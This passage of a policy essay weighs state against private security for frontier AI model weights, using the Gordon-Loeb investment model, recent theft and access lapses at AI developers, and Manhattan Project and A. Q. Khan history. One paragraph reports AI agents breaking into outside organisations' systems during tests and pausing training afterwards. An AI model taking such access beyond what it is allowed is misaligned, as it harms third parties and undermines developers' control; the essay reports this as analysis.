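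Victims would also find it harder to sue. People can claim damages from the federal government for some negligence, but not for decisions that involve policy judgement. Officials could argue that choosing how much to spend on security is such a decision. A fine would achieve little, because one part of the government would pay another.

Supporters can fairly say that government agencies and officials are still held accountable for failures. Congress can question officials in secret and cut budgets, and Linton Brooks lost his job over the Los Alamos breach. Aschenbrenner suggests that the Senate should confirm the key officials of a government AI project, since Congress as a whole, and even the Vice President, knew nothing of the Manhattan Project. Hastings-Woodhouse would add specialised auditors and a channel for a representative to argue an employee's safety concern without naming the employee.

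The security auditors should probably belong to a different department from the one that runs the project, and have their own budget and the right to report directly to Congress. They would still need the project's cooperation to see its most secret systems, and a president who wanted to hide a breach could order both departments to keep quiet.

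## Do profit incentives produce enough security?

How much outside pressure developers need depends on how much of the harm from a theft they would suffer. If a developer's own loss is close to society's, it already has good reason to buy about as much security as the public would want, and self-regulation with some government help may be enough. If its own loss is far smaller, even an honest and well-run company will spend too little. In *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018), the White House's Council of Economic Advisers concluded that businesses in general have this second problem, and that underinvesting in security can be rational for a company.

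AI developers might be an exception, since few companies own secrets as valuable as theirs.

### How much a company should spend

*The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) sets out what has become the standard model. A company has one set of information to protect, which is attacked with probability t. Without extra security, an attack succeeds with probability v. If it succeeds, the company loses λ dollars. The company cannot change t, but by spending z dollars it can lower the chance that an attack succeeds from v to S(z, v). Each extra dollar helps less than the one before, and no amount of spending makes the information perfectly safe.

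Gordon and Loeb write L for t × λ, the loss weighted by the chance of an attack. The company then tries to make this total as small as possible:

S(z, v) × L + z

A company's total cost is the loss it should still expect from security breaches plus what it spends on security. This total is lowest when one more dollar of security reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar. For two broad families of curves relating security spending to expected loss, Gordon and Loeb found that the best amount to spend never exceeds 37 per cent of the loss the company would expect with no extra security, and is usually much lower. This limit depends on the shape of the curve, and relaxing one of the model's assumptions can raise it to 100 per cent.

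The original model counts only the company's loss. In *Externalities and the Magnitude of Cyber Security Underinvestment by Private Sector Firms* (2015), Gordon, Loeb, William Lucyshyn and Lei Zhou added outsiders' losses and left the rest of the calculation unchanged. Under the same assumptions, they found that the extra security spending society would want is at most 37 per cent of the expected loss to outsiders.

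An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose a serious attempt to steal a developer's weights is certain to happen this year, and the chance that it succeeds is

S(z) = 0.2 / (0.01z + 1)

where z is in millions of dollars. With no extra spending, the thieves succeed one time in five. The first $100 million halves that chance, and the next $100 million only lowers it from 10 to 6.7 per cent. The best spend is where 0.01z + 1 equals the square root of 0.002L. If the theft would cost the developer $5 billion, L is 5,000, the square root of 10 is about 3.16, and the developer should spend about $216 million. If the theft would cost society as a whole $50 billion, the square root is 10 and the best spend is $900 million.

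The table adds two other possible values for the developer's own loss. The last column shows how much higher the total cost to society (expected losses plus security spending) is than if the developer had spent $900 million.

| Loss the spender counts | Best spend | Chance of theft that remains | Extra cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion (everyone's) | $900 million | 2% | None |
| $25 billion | $607 million | 2.8% | $0.1 billion |
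| $5 billion | $216 million | 6.3% | $1.5 billion |
| $1 billion | $41 million | 14% | $5.2 billion |

A developer that would lose $5 billion won't spend the other $684 million because that would save it only about $216 million, even though it would save society about $2.2 billion. But a developer that bears half of the total harm spends quite close to the right amount on its own. So self-regulation can work reasonably well even if much of the harm falls on outsiders, and it fails badly only when the developer's share is small.

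The gap between what a developer spends on security and what society would want it to spend can be much larger against a very capable attacker. Gordon and Loeb found that a company may do best to spend little or nothing on extremely vulnerable information, because protecting it costs more than it saves. In their second family of curves, the chance of a successful attack is v raised to the power (αz + 1), where v is the chance with no added spending, z is the added spending in millions of dollars, and α measures how well spending works. Suppose a foreign intelligence service would succeed 99 per cent of the time and α is 0.01. The first $100 million then lowers the chance only to 98 per cent. If a theft would cost the developer $5 billion, this saves it about $50 million, so it spends nothing. Society, with $50 billion at stake, would want to spend about $16 billion to reduce the chance to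 about 20 per cent.

These numbers are invented too, but they fit Ladish's expectation that commercial incentives might get companies to SL3 but very probably not to SL5. A developer could spend sensibly on defending against criminals and still have almost no financial reason to try to defend against a state.

### What the model leaves out

Gordon and Loeb assume the loss has a limit, and they exclude national assets and catastrophic losses. They also assume the company cares only about average outcomes. Most people would pay more than the average loss to avoid a catastrophe, so $900 million is probably too low if a stolen model could help cause one. A company that would go bankrupt before paying for the harm also has less to lose than Gordon and Loeb assume.

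Any estimate of the loss to society is a guess. Mitch and colleagues note that AI, unlike nuclear power or the electricity grid, has little history of security failures at private companies causing great public harm. They quote Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who called worries about societal threats from advanced AI "preposterously ridiculous". If he is right, the developer may bear most of the loss from a theft and so have roughly the right incentive to prevent it.

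The model also covers a single moment, so it leaves out the advantage of being first. This omission matters a great deal in AI because security can slow research. For example, two equal developers might each be deciding whether to adopt a security measure that would cost $200 million, prevent $300 million of the developer's own expected losses, and delay its next AI model by a few weeks. If only one developer adopts the measure, customers worth $1 billion move to the other.

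- If both adopt it, neither loses customers and each is $100 million better off.
- If only one adopts it, that company is $900 million worse off and its rival gains $1 billion.

When two companies are racing, each does better by refusing a security measure, whatever the other does, so neither adopts it even though it would have paid for itself. A race can therefore keep a developer from adopting even security that protects only that developer. This is probably the best argument for a common rule.

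Mitch and colleagues report that repeated failures in other competitive industries, including electricity and payment cards, often came from companies that put off security because they were short of money. AI developers have far more money than most utilities or shops, but they may be just as short of time.

Delaney and Acharya (2025), in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, give two more reasons to expect developers to underinvest in security. Developers all use some of the same free software, and a developer that pays to fix a flaw in that software also helps its competitors, so each would rather wait for another to do the work. A developer that waits for a breach before improving its security may also be too late, because it has to check every hardware component and software supplier.

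Finally, the model treats the threat as fixed, while real attackers adapt. As AI models become more capable, more groups will want to steal them. Attackers can also choose among developers, so if one company improves its defences, a spy who would be satisfied with any leading model may go to a weaker rival. The careful company has then protected itself but done little for the public. It can even have too much incentive to spend on defences that divert attackers, just as a burglar alarm may send the burglar next door. Public safety depends heavily on the least secure developer with a dangerous model, and that company may also have the least to lose from a theft.

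### What a theft costs the developer

Frontier weights are valuable. By 2025 the most expensive training runs cost nearly $1 billion, according to Delaney and Acharya. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026. They valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion when it listed in November. Supporters of self-regulation can reasonably argue that a company with so much to protect would care at least as much as any regulator about keeping its secrets.

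A developer whose technology is stolen still has its own copy. It loses only what the thief's use of the stolen copy takes from it, which depends on who the thief is.

The profit motive gives an AI developer the least reason to prevent the thefts that could hurt outsiders most. A commercial rival with a stolen model could do the most damage to the developer's business, because it could learn from the model, improve its own and win over customers. Part of the developer's loss would then be the rival's gain, so the developer might have more reason than society does to prevent this kind of theft. An intelligence service that used the model to break into power companies would take no customers, and the developer might lose almost nothing if nobody traced the attacks to the stolen model.

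Share prices provide some evidence of what a breach costs a company when the public learns about it. *The Economic Cost of Publicly Announced Information Security Breaches* (Campbell, Gordon, Loeb and Zhou, 2003) examined 43 breaches and found little clear effect overall, but shares fell by about 5 per cent on average when someone had gained access to confidential data. *The Effect of Internet Security Breach Announcements on Market Value* (Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan, 2004) examined 66 breaches and found an average fall of 2.1 per cent within two days of the announcement.

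Later studies with larger samples mostly found smaller losses. *Is There a Cost to Privacy Breaches?* (2006), by Alessandro Acquisti, Allan Friedman and Rahul Telang, studied 79 cases in which companies exposed personal data and found that share prices fell about 0.6 per cent on the day of the news. The Council of Economic Advisers examined 290 incidents and estimated an average fall of about 0.8 per cent over seven days.

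A company worth $1.5 trillion would lose $12 billion if its value fell by even 0.8 per cent. If the developer in the first example expected to lose that much, its best spend would be about $390 million, which would leave a 4.1 per cent chance of theft. The extra cost to society would be about $0.5 billion, a third of the cost when the developer expects to lose $5 billion. So if these percentages apply to the largest AI companies, their incentives are considerably better than the original example suggests.

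There are good reasons to doubt that profit incentives produce enough security. Most of the companies in these studies were much smaller, and many of the incidents involved customer records or websites knocked offline. Share prices can also recover. Equifax lost about a third of its market value in the week after it announced its 2017 breach, but its share price had recovered about two years later.

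Direct costs are often small too. In *Examining the Costs and Causes of Cyber Incidents* (2016), Sasha Romanosky of RAND analysed a sample of more than 12,000 incidents and estimated that a typical one cost the company less than $200,000, or about 0.4 per cent of its yearly revenue. That was roughly what such a company spent on computer security each year. Romanosky suggested that many companies might therefore have little reason to spend more. But the theft of a frontier model would be far from typical, so these figures are a poor guide to it.

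A more basic limitation of all these studies is that investors can react only to breaches they hear about, so an undetected theft has no effect on the share price. This also gives a company a slightly perverse incentive, since better monitoring may uncover a theft that it then has to disclose.

### Lapses at developers

A successful theft doesn't by itself prove that the developer spent too little. In the first example, the chance of theft is still 2 per cent when the developer spends exactly what society would want. Failure to take an inexpensive precaution is better evidence, because even a company that cared only about its own losses should have taken it.

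William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee, told a Senate subcommittee in September 2024 that for long periods, flaws would have let him or hundreds of other engineers bypass access controls and steal the company's most advanced models, including GPT-4. Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former employee, said he had warned OpenAI's board in a memo that the company was doing too little to stop foreign spies. Mitch and colleagues also cite former employees of frontier developers who blamed lax safety and security on a desire not to slow progress towards more powerful systems.

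These accounts support the argument about racing, but they come from people unhappy enough to speak out, and they mostly describe 2023 and early 2024. OpenAI disputed Aschenbrenner's description of its security, and the company has changed a great deal since that period.

The intrusion into OpenAI's staff forum in early 2023 fits these accounts fairly well. The hacker learned how the company's researchers design their models and had no known ties to a foreign government, according to Delaney and Acharya. The New York Times reported that the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. It also reported that executives did not tell the FBI, partly because they thought the hacker was a private individual, and did not tell the public because no customer data had been stolen. The company based its decision about public disclosure on harm to customers, whereas an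 outsider worried about what a thief might do with the technology would have used a different test.

The theft at Google is harder to blame on a weak incentive, because the company had strong commercial reasons to protect the stolen information. Linwei Ding, a software engineer, uploaded confidential files about Google's AI chips and about the software that links thousands of them into a supercomputer. Prosecutors said at his trial that he moved more than 500 files to a personal account over roughly a year, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. The indictment had alleged more than 1,000. During that time he took part in investor meetings for one Chinese company and founded another. Prosecutors also said he had an intern use his identification card to make it seem he was in the office while he was in China.

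According to the indictment, Ding pasted material from Google's files into a notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them, which helped him avoid immediate detection. Google found these earlier uploads only around the start of 2024, after it had caught him uploading more files and begun investigating him.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. In August, the judge threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". At sentencing in September, the judge called it a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". Ding received one day less than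 12 months in prison and had to pay more than $189,000 in restitution, according to Business Today (2026).

If the judge's first description is fair, a disorganised thief evaded one of the world's best-funded security teams for about a year. This suggests that a strong commercial incentive doesn't guarantee good protection against insiders. A prison sentence of less than a year may also do little to deter an employee if a foreign company offers them a fortune.

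Anthropic had three lapses within about two months in the spring of 2026. In March, a misconfigured content management system revealed information about its Mythos Preview model before the planned announcement. Later that month, Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool.

The third was more serious. Anthropic had limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reports that a handful of people in a private online forum gained access to the model on the day Anthropic announced this plan in April, and used it regularly afterwards. A member who worked for one of Anthropic's contractors helped them get in. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Bloomberg's source said the group had not used the model for hacking, and supported the account with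 screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic said it had no sign that the activity had spread beyond the contractor or affected its own systems.

None of the reports suggests that anyone copied the weights, so Anthropic could still cut the group off. But closer control of contractors' access should have been cheap compared with the value of the model. *Closing the AI Security Gap* cites these lapses as a sign of low baseline security. That seems a fair concern, although one company's mistakes over two months don't show how well it would withstand a serious attempt to steal its weights.

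Outsiders can also cause security lapses. In July 2025 a member of the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models, according to Delaney and Acharya. The government may be able to help developers with security, but its staff can also put that security at risk.

### What developers have done without being forced

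Developers have made security improvements that no law required. When Anthropic activated its ASL-3 standard in May 2025, it said it had put more than 100 security controls in place, including a requirement that two people approve some actions. Delaney and Acharya note that Google stated its protection of Gemini 2.5 was in line with RAND's SL2. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Such frameworks are mostly promises, but they suggest that companies expect some benefit from appearing careful.

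OpenAI's response to DeepSeek is perhaps the clearest example of a commercial motive leading a developer to improve its security. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released a cheap and capable model, and OpenAI accused it of distilling OpenAI's models. In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had since been tightening security faster. It kept more of its technology on computers with no outside connection, limited which employees could know about sensitive projects, and scanned fingerprints at some office doors. Many of these measures also make it harder for a spy to steal model weights, so the public benefited from OpenAI's wish to protect its business.

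But the trigger was a competitor that threatened OpenAI's sales. The 2023 hacker posed no such threat, and there is no public sign of a comparable effort right after the hack. Two cases are weak evidence, but they fit the expectation that developers will respond more strongly to commercial rivals than to other thieves.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their own AI agents had got into outside organisations' computer systems during tests. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until late August. Anthropic stopped hacking evaluations by outside parties and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). After another lapse in September, OpenAI announced a wider pause covering its most capable models, and by the end of the month it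 had reportedly shelved the planned release of a new model.

No regulator ordered these pauses, and the companies lost time in a very competitive market by making them. That counts against the claim that developers will always put speed first. OpenAI slowed down even though, in the race example, a company that slows down alone loses customers.

Several things could explain the pause. The incidents were public and embarrassing, and business customers may avoid a developer whose agents attack other companies. Congress was already considering the FRONTIER Act, so pausing voluntarily might also have helped fend off stricter rules. If so, part of the incentive came from the threat of regulation and might weaken without it. Managers may also have thought that continuing was wrong.

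The incentives seem to have worked, but late. Both companies acted after their agents had reached outsiders' systems, and OpenAI's first pause did not prevent the lapse in September. Learning from mistakes is reasonable when the damage is limited and a company can undo much of it, but it is a poor approach to weight theft, because pausing afterwards does not bring back the stolen copy. A theft that stays secret might not even produce the public embarrassment that seems to have prompted the pauses. The incidents also involved agents getting out rather than theft, so the companies' response is only indirect evidence of how much they would spend on preventing theft.

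### What would settle the question

Security budgets would be the most direct evidence, but securities rules don't require listed companies to publish them. JPMorgan Chase, a bank with a clear incentive to prevent theft, said in 2019 that it spent almost $600 million a year on cybersecurity. A comparable figure for each AI developer would at least show whether its spending is closer to $41 million or $900 million.

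A useful budget would separate the protection of weights and insights from ordinary security, such as guarding customer accounts. It would also include the cost of delays to research, which may exceed spending on staff and equipment. The developer could share the details confidentially with a regulator.

A large budget can still buy poor security, so outsiders would also need independent penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break in. The same team should test every developer with the same time and resources. How the testers got in would be as informative as whether they did:

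- If they used a flaw that the developer could have fixed for little money, the problem is probably poor management. Expert help and regular testing might be enough.
- If they succeeded only through methods that are very expensive to stop, the developer may be spending what makes sense for its own business. Only outside money or outside pressure would then change much.
- If the developer knew about the weakness and had put off fixing it to avoid delaying a model, a common rule for all developers would help most.

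The last kind of evidence is what happens when a binding rule takes effect. American states passed laws at different times requiring companies to tell people about breaches of their data, so in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011), Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti could compare states with and without such a law. They estimated that the laws reduced identity theft from these breaches by about 6 per cent on average, which suggests that companies had been doing somewhat too little before.

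A similar study of AI developers would be much harder, because there are few of them and most of the laws apply to all of them at once. The effect of the European rules would be especially hard to isolate, because the Commission gained its enforcement powers in August 2026, just as developers were responding to the summer's incidents. A rise in spending that autumn could be due to either.

A rule requiring a specific security level, such as SL3, would give a clearer answer. If developers then spent much more on security and testers found it much harder to break in, profit alone had not been producing enough security. If spending hardly changed, developers might already have reached that level, or the regulator might not be checking compliance. Penetration tests before and after the rule took effect would show which explanation was right.

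## Did state-directed weapons programmes keep their secrets?

Supporters of state direction often cite the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme that built the first atomic bombs. The executive order behind the Genesis Mission, a Trump administration programme to speed up science with AI, calls the mission "comparable in urgency and ambition" to the Manhattan Project, according to South China Morning Post's *Likening Trump's AI mission to the Manhattan Project is sadly mistaken*. The wartime project had soldiers, fences, censors and a vast budget, so its record is a good test of whether a state can keep secrets that a company can't. Private firms did most of its work, and their contracts show what a government can ask of a company.

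### Private companies in the Manhattan Project

The US Army ran the Manhattan Project under General Leslie Groves and hired contractors to operate its main sites. The table shows four of them, with cost shares from *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, a 2022 study by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord.

| Contractor | What it ran | Payment on top of costs | Share of the project's cost |
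|---|---|---|---|
| DuPont | Plutonium plants at Hanford, Washington | $1 in total | 20% |
| Union Carbide | A uranium enrichment plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee | About $75,000 a month | 26% |
| Tennessee Eastman | Another enrichment plant at Oak Ridge | $22,500 a month, plus a sum for each production line | 24% |
| University of California | The bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico | No profit | 4% |

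The government owned the sites and reimbursed the contractors' costs. DuPont, which made chemicals and explosives, hesitated to take the job. Its experts thought regular plutonium production in 1945 was possible but unlikely, according to the Department of Energy's *DuPont Company*. Groves told the executives that the outcome of the war might depend on them, and DuPont accepted in December 1942. Critics had called the company a merchant of death after the First World War, so it refused to make a profit. Time's *How to Make a Buck* reported that its fee for building the $350 million Hanford plant was one dollar. DuPont also gave the government all patent rights, and the government agreed to cover any losses or liabilities.

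Groves's officers set the security rules and investigated employees, while the contractors applied the rules at their plants. DuPont kept the work in a separate division. Some smaller suppliers knew little or nothing about the radioactive materials they handled or their possible dangers, according to a Department of Energy document. These suppliers had to rely on the project's own scientists to protect their workers, so secrecy made it harder for those workers to hold anyone to account.

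Removing profit probably did little for security, because reimbursing costs had already removed the usual reason to skimp. Union Carbide and Tennessee Eastman earned fees, but they couldn't increase them by hiring fewer guards, since the government paid for the guards. However, a company with a fixed fee and a government promise to cover its losses also stood to lose little money if a secret leaked.

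DuPont worked for a dollar but still set its own terms. It insisted on complete control of the plutonium plants, which suited Groves because it saved him a lot of coordination. It left Hanford in 1946, despite a plea from the Secretary of War. When the government asked it to build new reactors in 1950, it demanded full responsibility for them and a letter from President Truman confirming that national security required the work.

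### What the security stopped and what it missed

Physicists tried voluntary secrecy before the state imposed any. In early 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee, asked colleagues not to publish results that might lead to a bomb. Enrico Fermi, in New York, reluctantly agreed, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published two articles in *Nature*. A week after the second, German officials held a secret meeting that led immediately to a nuclear project in the war office. Voluntary secrecy later worked better in the United States. The discoverers of plutonium wrote up their results for a journal but kept the details unpublished until after the war, as Bernstein recounts in *Secrets*. Szilard's first attempt was weak because any one group could refuse, and voluntary promises between AI developers have the same weakness.

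Groves's system was much stricter. Employees learned only what they needed for their own jobs, and most didn't know what they were helping to make. At Los Alamos, security officers read the mail and listened to telephone calls. The project stayed largely out of the news even though about 500,000 people worked on it at some point, and as far as anyone can tell, Germany and Japan learned very little about it.

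The system did far worse against the Soviet Union, which was then an American ally. Wellerstein (2015), in *Why spy?*, points out that Groves's security forces did not catch a single spy at Los Alamos. At least four people who worked there passed secrets to Moscow:

- Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist and communist who came with the British team, supplied a detailed description of the plutonium bomb.
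- Theodore Hall, an American physicist who was 19 when he offered to help, gave the Soviets a second source on the design.
- David Greenglass, an American soldier who worked as a machinist, described the shaped explosives that set off the bomb.
- Oscar Seborer, another American, passed on design information between 1944 and 1946. Historians identified him only in 2019, according to The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019).

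None of the four worked for a profit-making contractor, so removing the profit motive wouldn't have kept them out. But Russell McNutt, an engineer who gave the Soviets plans for an Oak Ridge plant, worked for Kellex, the private firm that designed the plant.

Several weaknesses helped Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project. Groves later told Congress that his security staff had concentrated more on leaks and careless talk than on disloyal employees. The Army and the FBI shared the job of catching spies but got on badly. Physicists were also scarce, and some sympathised with the Soviet Union, so the project couldn't be very selective about whom it hired.

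Britain was another weak point. The British had cleared Fuchs, and the Americans accepted their judgement. The historian John Earl Haynes told Voices of the Manhattan Project, an oral history archive, that for a couple of years the British atomic programme was Moscow's main source of knowledge about the Manhattan Project. An allied AI project, such as the one Belfield proposes, would also depend on its partners' vetting.

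The government caught the spies too late. American codebreakers identified Fuchs from Soviet telegrams in 1949, and he confessed in January 1950, five months after the first Soviet bomb test. A British court sentenced him to 14 years in prison, and an American court sentenced Greenglass to 15. Hall was never charged, because officials didn't want to reveal the decoded telegrams and had little other evidence they could use. No contractor was penalised for employing the spies or for failing to notice what they did, and the University of California went on running Los Alamos for another half-century.

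Efforts to keep secrets sometimes gave information away. Soviet scientists guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb when well-known physicists stopped publishing. In August 1945 the US government released the Smyth Report, an official account meant to separate what scientists could discuss from what they had to keep secret. The first version included a sentence about a problem that can make a reactor shut itself down, but officials removed that sentence from the second. Ord describes how the Soviets compared the two versions line by line and learned from the deletion that the problem was important.

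The Soviet programme was a mixture of open and secret. Ord considers it much less secret than the American one, and tells how a physicist who got lost on his way to the Moscow laboratory asked some children for directions. One of them told him it was over the fence, where they were making the atomic bomb. Yet the name of Yulii Khariton, who ran the Soviet bomb laboratory, did not become public until the 1980s. American experts also failed to predict when the first Soviet bomb would be ready, as Gordin discusses in *How Long Until Armageddon?*. No democracy could copy the coercion in the Soviet programme, where the secret police kept a representative at each nuclear plant and scientists believed they might be shot if the first test failed.

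### How much time the spies saved

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after the Americans. The bomb closely followed the American plutonium design. Historians agree that the stolen information was useful but disagree about how much time it saved.

David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet programme, estimated in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that spying saved the Soviets about two to three years, and that without it they would have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952. Ord reports that estimates often range from one to two years. The historian Richard Rhodes put the saving at two years, mainly because spies told the Soviets in March 1943 that a reactor could make plutonium for a bomb, which they might otherwise have learned only in August 1945.

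That reasoning may overstate the saving, because the Soviets could do little with the information at first. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway says that a British report showing a bomb was feasible reached Moscow in October 1941, as German troops approached the city, and that nobody acted on it. Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, also suspected a trap. By Holloway's estimate, the Soviet project had only about 1,000 people in early 1945, and it became a top priority only after Hiroshima.

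Michael Gordin went further in *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009). He thought it an open question whether the stolen data saved the Soviets any time, because they checked it so laboriously, though it certainly spared them some uncertainty. Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, couldn't tell most colleagues about the spying, so he would suggest a promising line of research in a meeting and they would then do the work independently, according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995). Wellerstein also thinks the time saved is hard to measure, partly because the Soviets redid the work. He adds that making the plutonium or enriched uranium is most of the job, and the Soviets had to solve much of that themselves.

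Holloway's estimate still seems more plausible than no saving at all, because checking a design is usually easier than inventing one. Fuchs and Hall also sent similar accounts, which made it less likely that the Americans had planted a false design. Uranium supplies also mattered a great deal. In 1945 a Soviet team found about 100 tonnes of uranium oxide hidden in a German town, and Kurchatov thought this saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. That lucky find may have saved nearly as much time as years of spying.

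### From state monopoly to licensed industry

After the war, Congress turned the Army's temporary arrangements into a legal monopoly. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the new civilian Atomic Energy Commission ownership of fissile material (the uranium and plutonium that can fuel a bomb) and of nearly all the plants that could make it. Companies could no longer patent inventions useful only for atomic weapons or for making this material.

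The Act also created a category called "restricted data", which covered information about making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material, and using that material to generate power. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it was secret from its creation until the commission released it. A person who passed it on to harm the United States could face life in prison or death.

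Private companies kept working with the technology even though the state had a monopoly on owning it. General Electric replaced DuPont at Hanford, Union Carbide stayed at Oak Ridge, and the commission continued to pay contractors to run its plants.

Congress partly opened the nuclear industry to private companies in 1954, though weapons remained a state business. Reactors might now generate electricity commercially, and the government's monopoly protected less than it had in 1946 because the Soviet Union and Britain both had bombs. The new Atomic Energy Act let companies own reactors under licence, but they could only lease the fuel until Congress let them own it from 1964. Companies could also get permits to see secret information useful for civilian power if their staff passed security checks.

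A similar division would be harder to draw for AI. A power reactor is very different from a bomb, but the same AI model might help both programmers and hackers.

The born-secret rule survived the change in 1954, but a later court case showed its limits. In 1979 Howard Morland, a journalist with no security clearance, used public sources and interviews to write an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government got a court order to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing it. Six months later a newspaper published similar information, and the government dropped the case. A similar rule for AI would probably work worse, because more people could independently discover a better way to train a model than could design a hydrogen bomb, and AI researchers share far more of their work.

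### A. Q. Khan and the centrifuge designs

Centrifuges enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas at high speed. The enriched uranium can be used in power stations or, if enriched further, in bombs. In 1971 the British, Dutch and West German governments founded URENCO to develop the technology commercially. Centrifuge work was already classified, so the company had to follow security rules agreed by the three states.

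In 1972 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined FDO, an Amsterdam engineering subcontractor that worked on centrifuges for URENCO's Dutch partner. His clearance was limited, but he visited the enrichment plant at Almelo and in 1974 spent about two weeks there translating secret German documents. By the time he returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975, he had information about several centrifuge designs and the companies that supplied parts. He soon took charge of Pakistan's effort to enrich uranium for a bomb.

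Frits Veerman, a photographer who shared an office with Khan at FDO, reported his suspicions to his superiors. FDO later dismissed him, and the Dutch authority for whistleblowers concluded in 2020 that he had suffered for speaking up. *How the Netherlands made it possible to create the Islamic nuclear bomb* (2016), published by the SP, a Dutch left-wing party, quotes a witness who says he refused orders to burn letters and keep quiet.

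The Dutch state also knew something was wrong before Khan left. In 1975, officials had him moved to work with less access to centrifuge secrets, but nobody arrested him. Ruud Lubbers, who was economics minister at the time, said in 2005 that the CIA had asked the Dutch to let Khan go so that it could watch him. The CIA has not publicly confirmed this. If Lubbers was right, the state deliberately took a risk that it couldn't control.

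The public learned about Khan's activities from a German television programme in 1979. A secret Dutch inquiry that year concluded that he could have collected all the centrifuge knowledge at FDO, including a design that was then very advanced, according to Kernenergie in Nederland (2005), a Dutch website on nuclear power. In February 1980 the Dutch parliament received a heavily edited version of the inquiry's report that omitted this design. A British MP complained that the Dutch had known about security breaches for four years before telling Britain, according to Hansard (1980), the record of the British Parliament.

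Almost nobody was held accountable for the loss. In 1983 a Dutch court sentenced Khan, who was safely in Pakistan, to four years in prison for trying to obtain more secrets. An appeal court overturned the verdict on a technicality, and prosecutors never retried him. Years later, a court acquitted Henk Slebos, a Dutch businessman who traded with Khan, over a 2001 export to Pakistan because, according to Arms Control Wonk (2006), the government had not promptly told him that the export was illegal. URENCO stayed in business and grew. Hansard (1979) records that the three governments promised closer monitoring of their security rules and regular reports from their security authorities.

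In 2004 Khan admitted selling nuclear technology beyond Pakistan, to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Diplomats told the Los Angeles Times that international inspectors in Libya had been shown centrifuge equipment clearly based on the designs of URENCO's Dutch and German branches (*Dutch Confirm Possible Spread of Arms Secrets*).

Governments founded URENCO, classified its technology and set its rules, so this was not simply a failure of private industry, even if it looks like one beside the guarded laboratories of the Manhattan Project. The Carnegie Endowment (2013) notes that these governments, not the shareholders, are ultimately responsible for protecting URENCO's secrets. The case is a stronger argument for checking subcontractors than for changing who owns the main company. AI developers already have a similar problem, since Anthropic's contractor gave outsiders a way into Mythos Preview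 in 2026.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Many researchers use nuclear history to think about AI, while others object that the technologies are too different. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviews 43 works that draw on this history and lists several objections to the comparison: AI has many civilian uses, it consists largely of software, private companies lead its development, and experts disagree about its dangers. She still defends the comparison, because people can use a historical case to avoid a policy that failed or to think of new ones, even if the technologies differ. Ord similarly treats the bomb's history as a source of useful hints but warns against expecting events to repeat themselves.

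Both positions are reasonable, but they support only a limited use of the Manhattan Project as evidence. Strict state security failed to stop determined insiders there, but one case, involving an unusually capable Soviet spy network, can't show how often a similar AI project would fail. Ord guesses that key ideas would leak within about two months to two years, even with security as good as at Los Alamos.

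The biggest difference between nuclear and AI theft is that a bomb needs physical material, whereas a model's weights are files. No known spy took more than a tiny sample of fissile material from the wartime project. The Soviets got designs and then had to build mines, reactors and factories, a task that occupied more than 600,000 people by 1951. Algorithmic insights are fairly similar to those designs, because a thief still has to build something with them. Stolen weights are already a finished product, so the estimates that spies saved the Soviets one to three years are a poor guide to how much time stolen weights would save.

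The large size of model weights makes them easier to protect than technical insights. By one Soviet estimate, the atomic spies delivered about 10,000 typewritten pages, or roughly 20 megabytes of text at 2,000 characters a page. A transfer limit of one megabyte a second would delay a thief copying a large model for weeks, but it would let all those pages out in 20 seconds. A state facility could therefore protect weights with physical controls that would do almost nothing for insights. Los Alamos had the harder task because its most important secrets could fit in a spy's notes.

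The Manhattan Project also had only one customer and could close its plants to everyone except the people who worked there. AI developers serve millions of people, often from data centres in several places, and every copy of the weights needs protection. URENCO is a closer comparison because it sold a service to civilian customers and relied on subcontractors. A national project could reduce the risk by using its most dangerous models only inside a few guarded sites, but it would give up the sales that now help pay for their development.

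Wartime made strict security easier to accept. Scientists let the Army read their mail because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first, and DuPont left once the war was over. Even during the war, many workers quit because of bad working conditions, which is partly why a project with about 125,000 people at its peak employed 500,000 in all. AI researchers can usually find another well-paid job, and many would take one if the government started opening their letters. They might accept such controls if superintelligence looked close and China seemed about to get it first, as Aschenbrenner would argue, but a security plan shouldn't depend on that.

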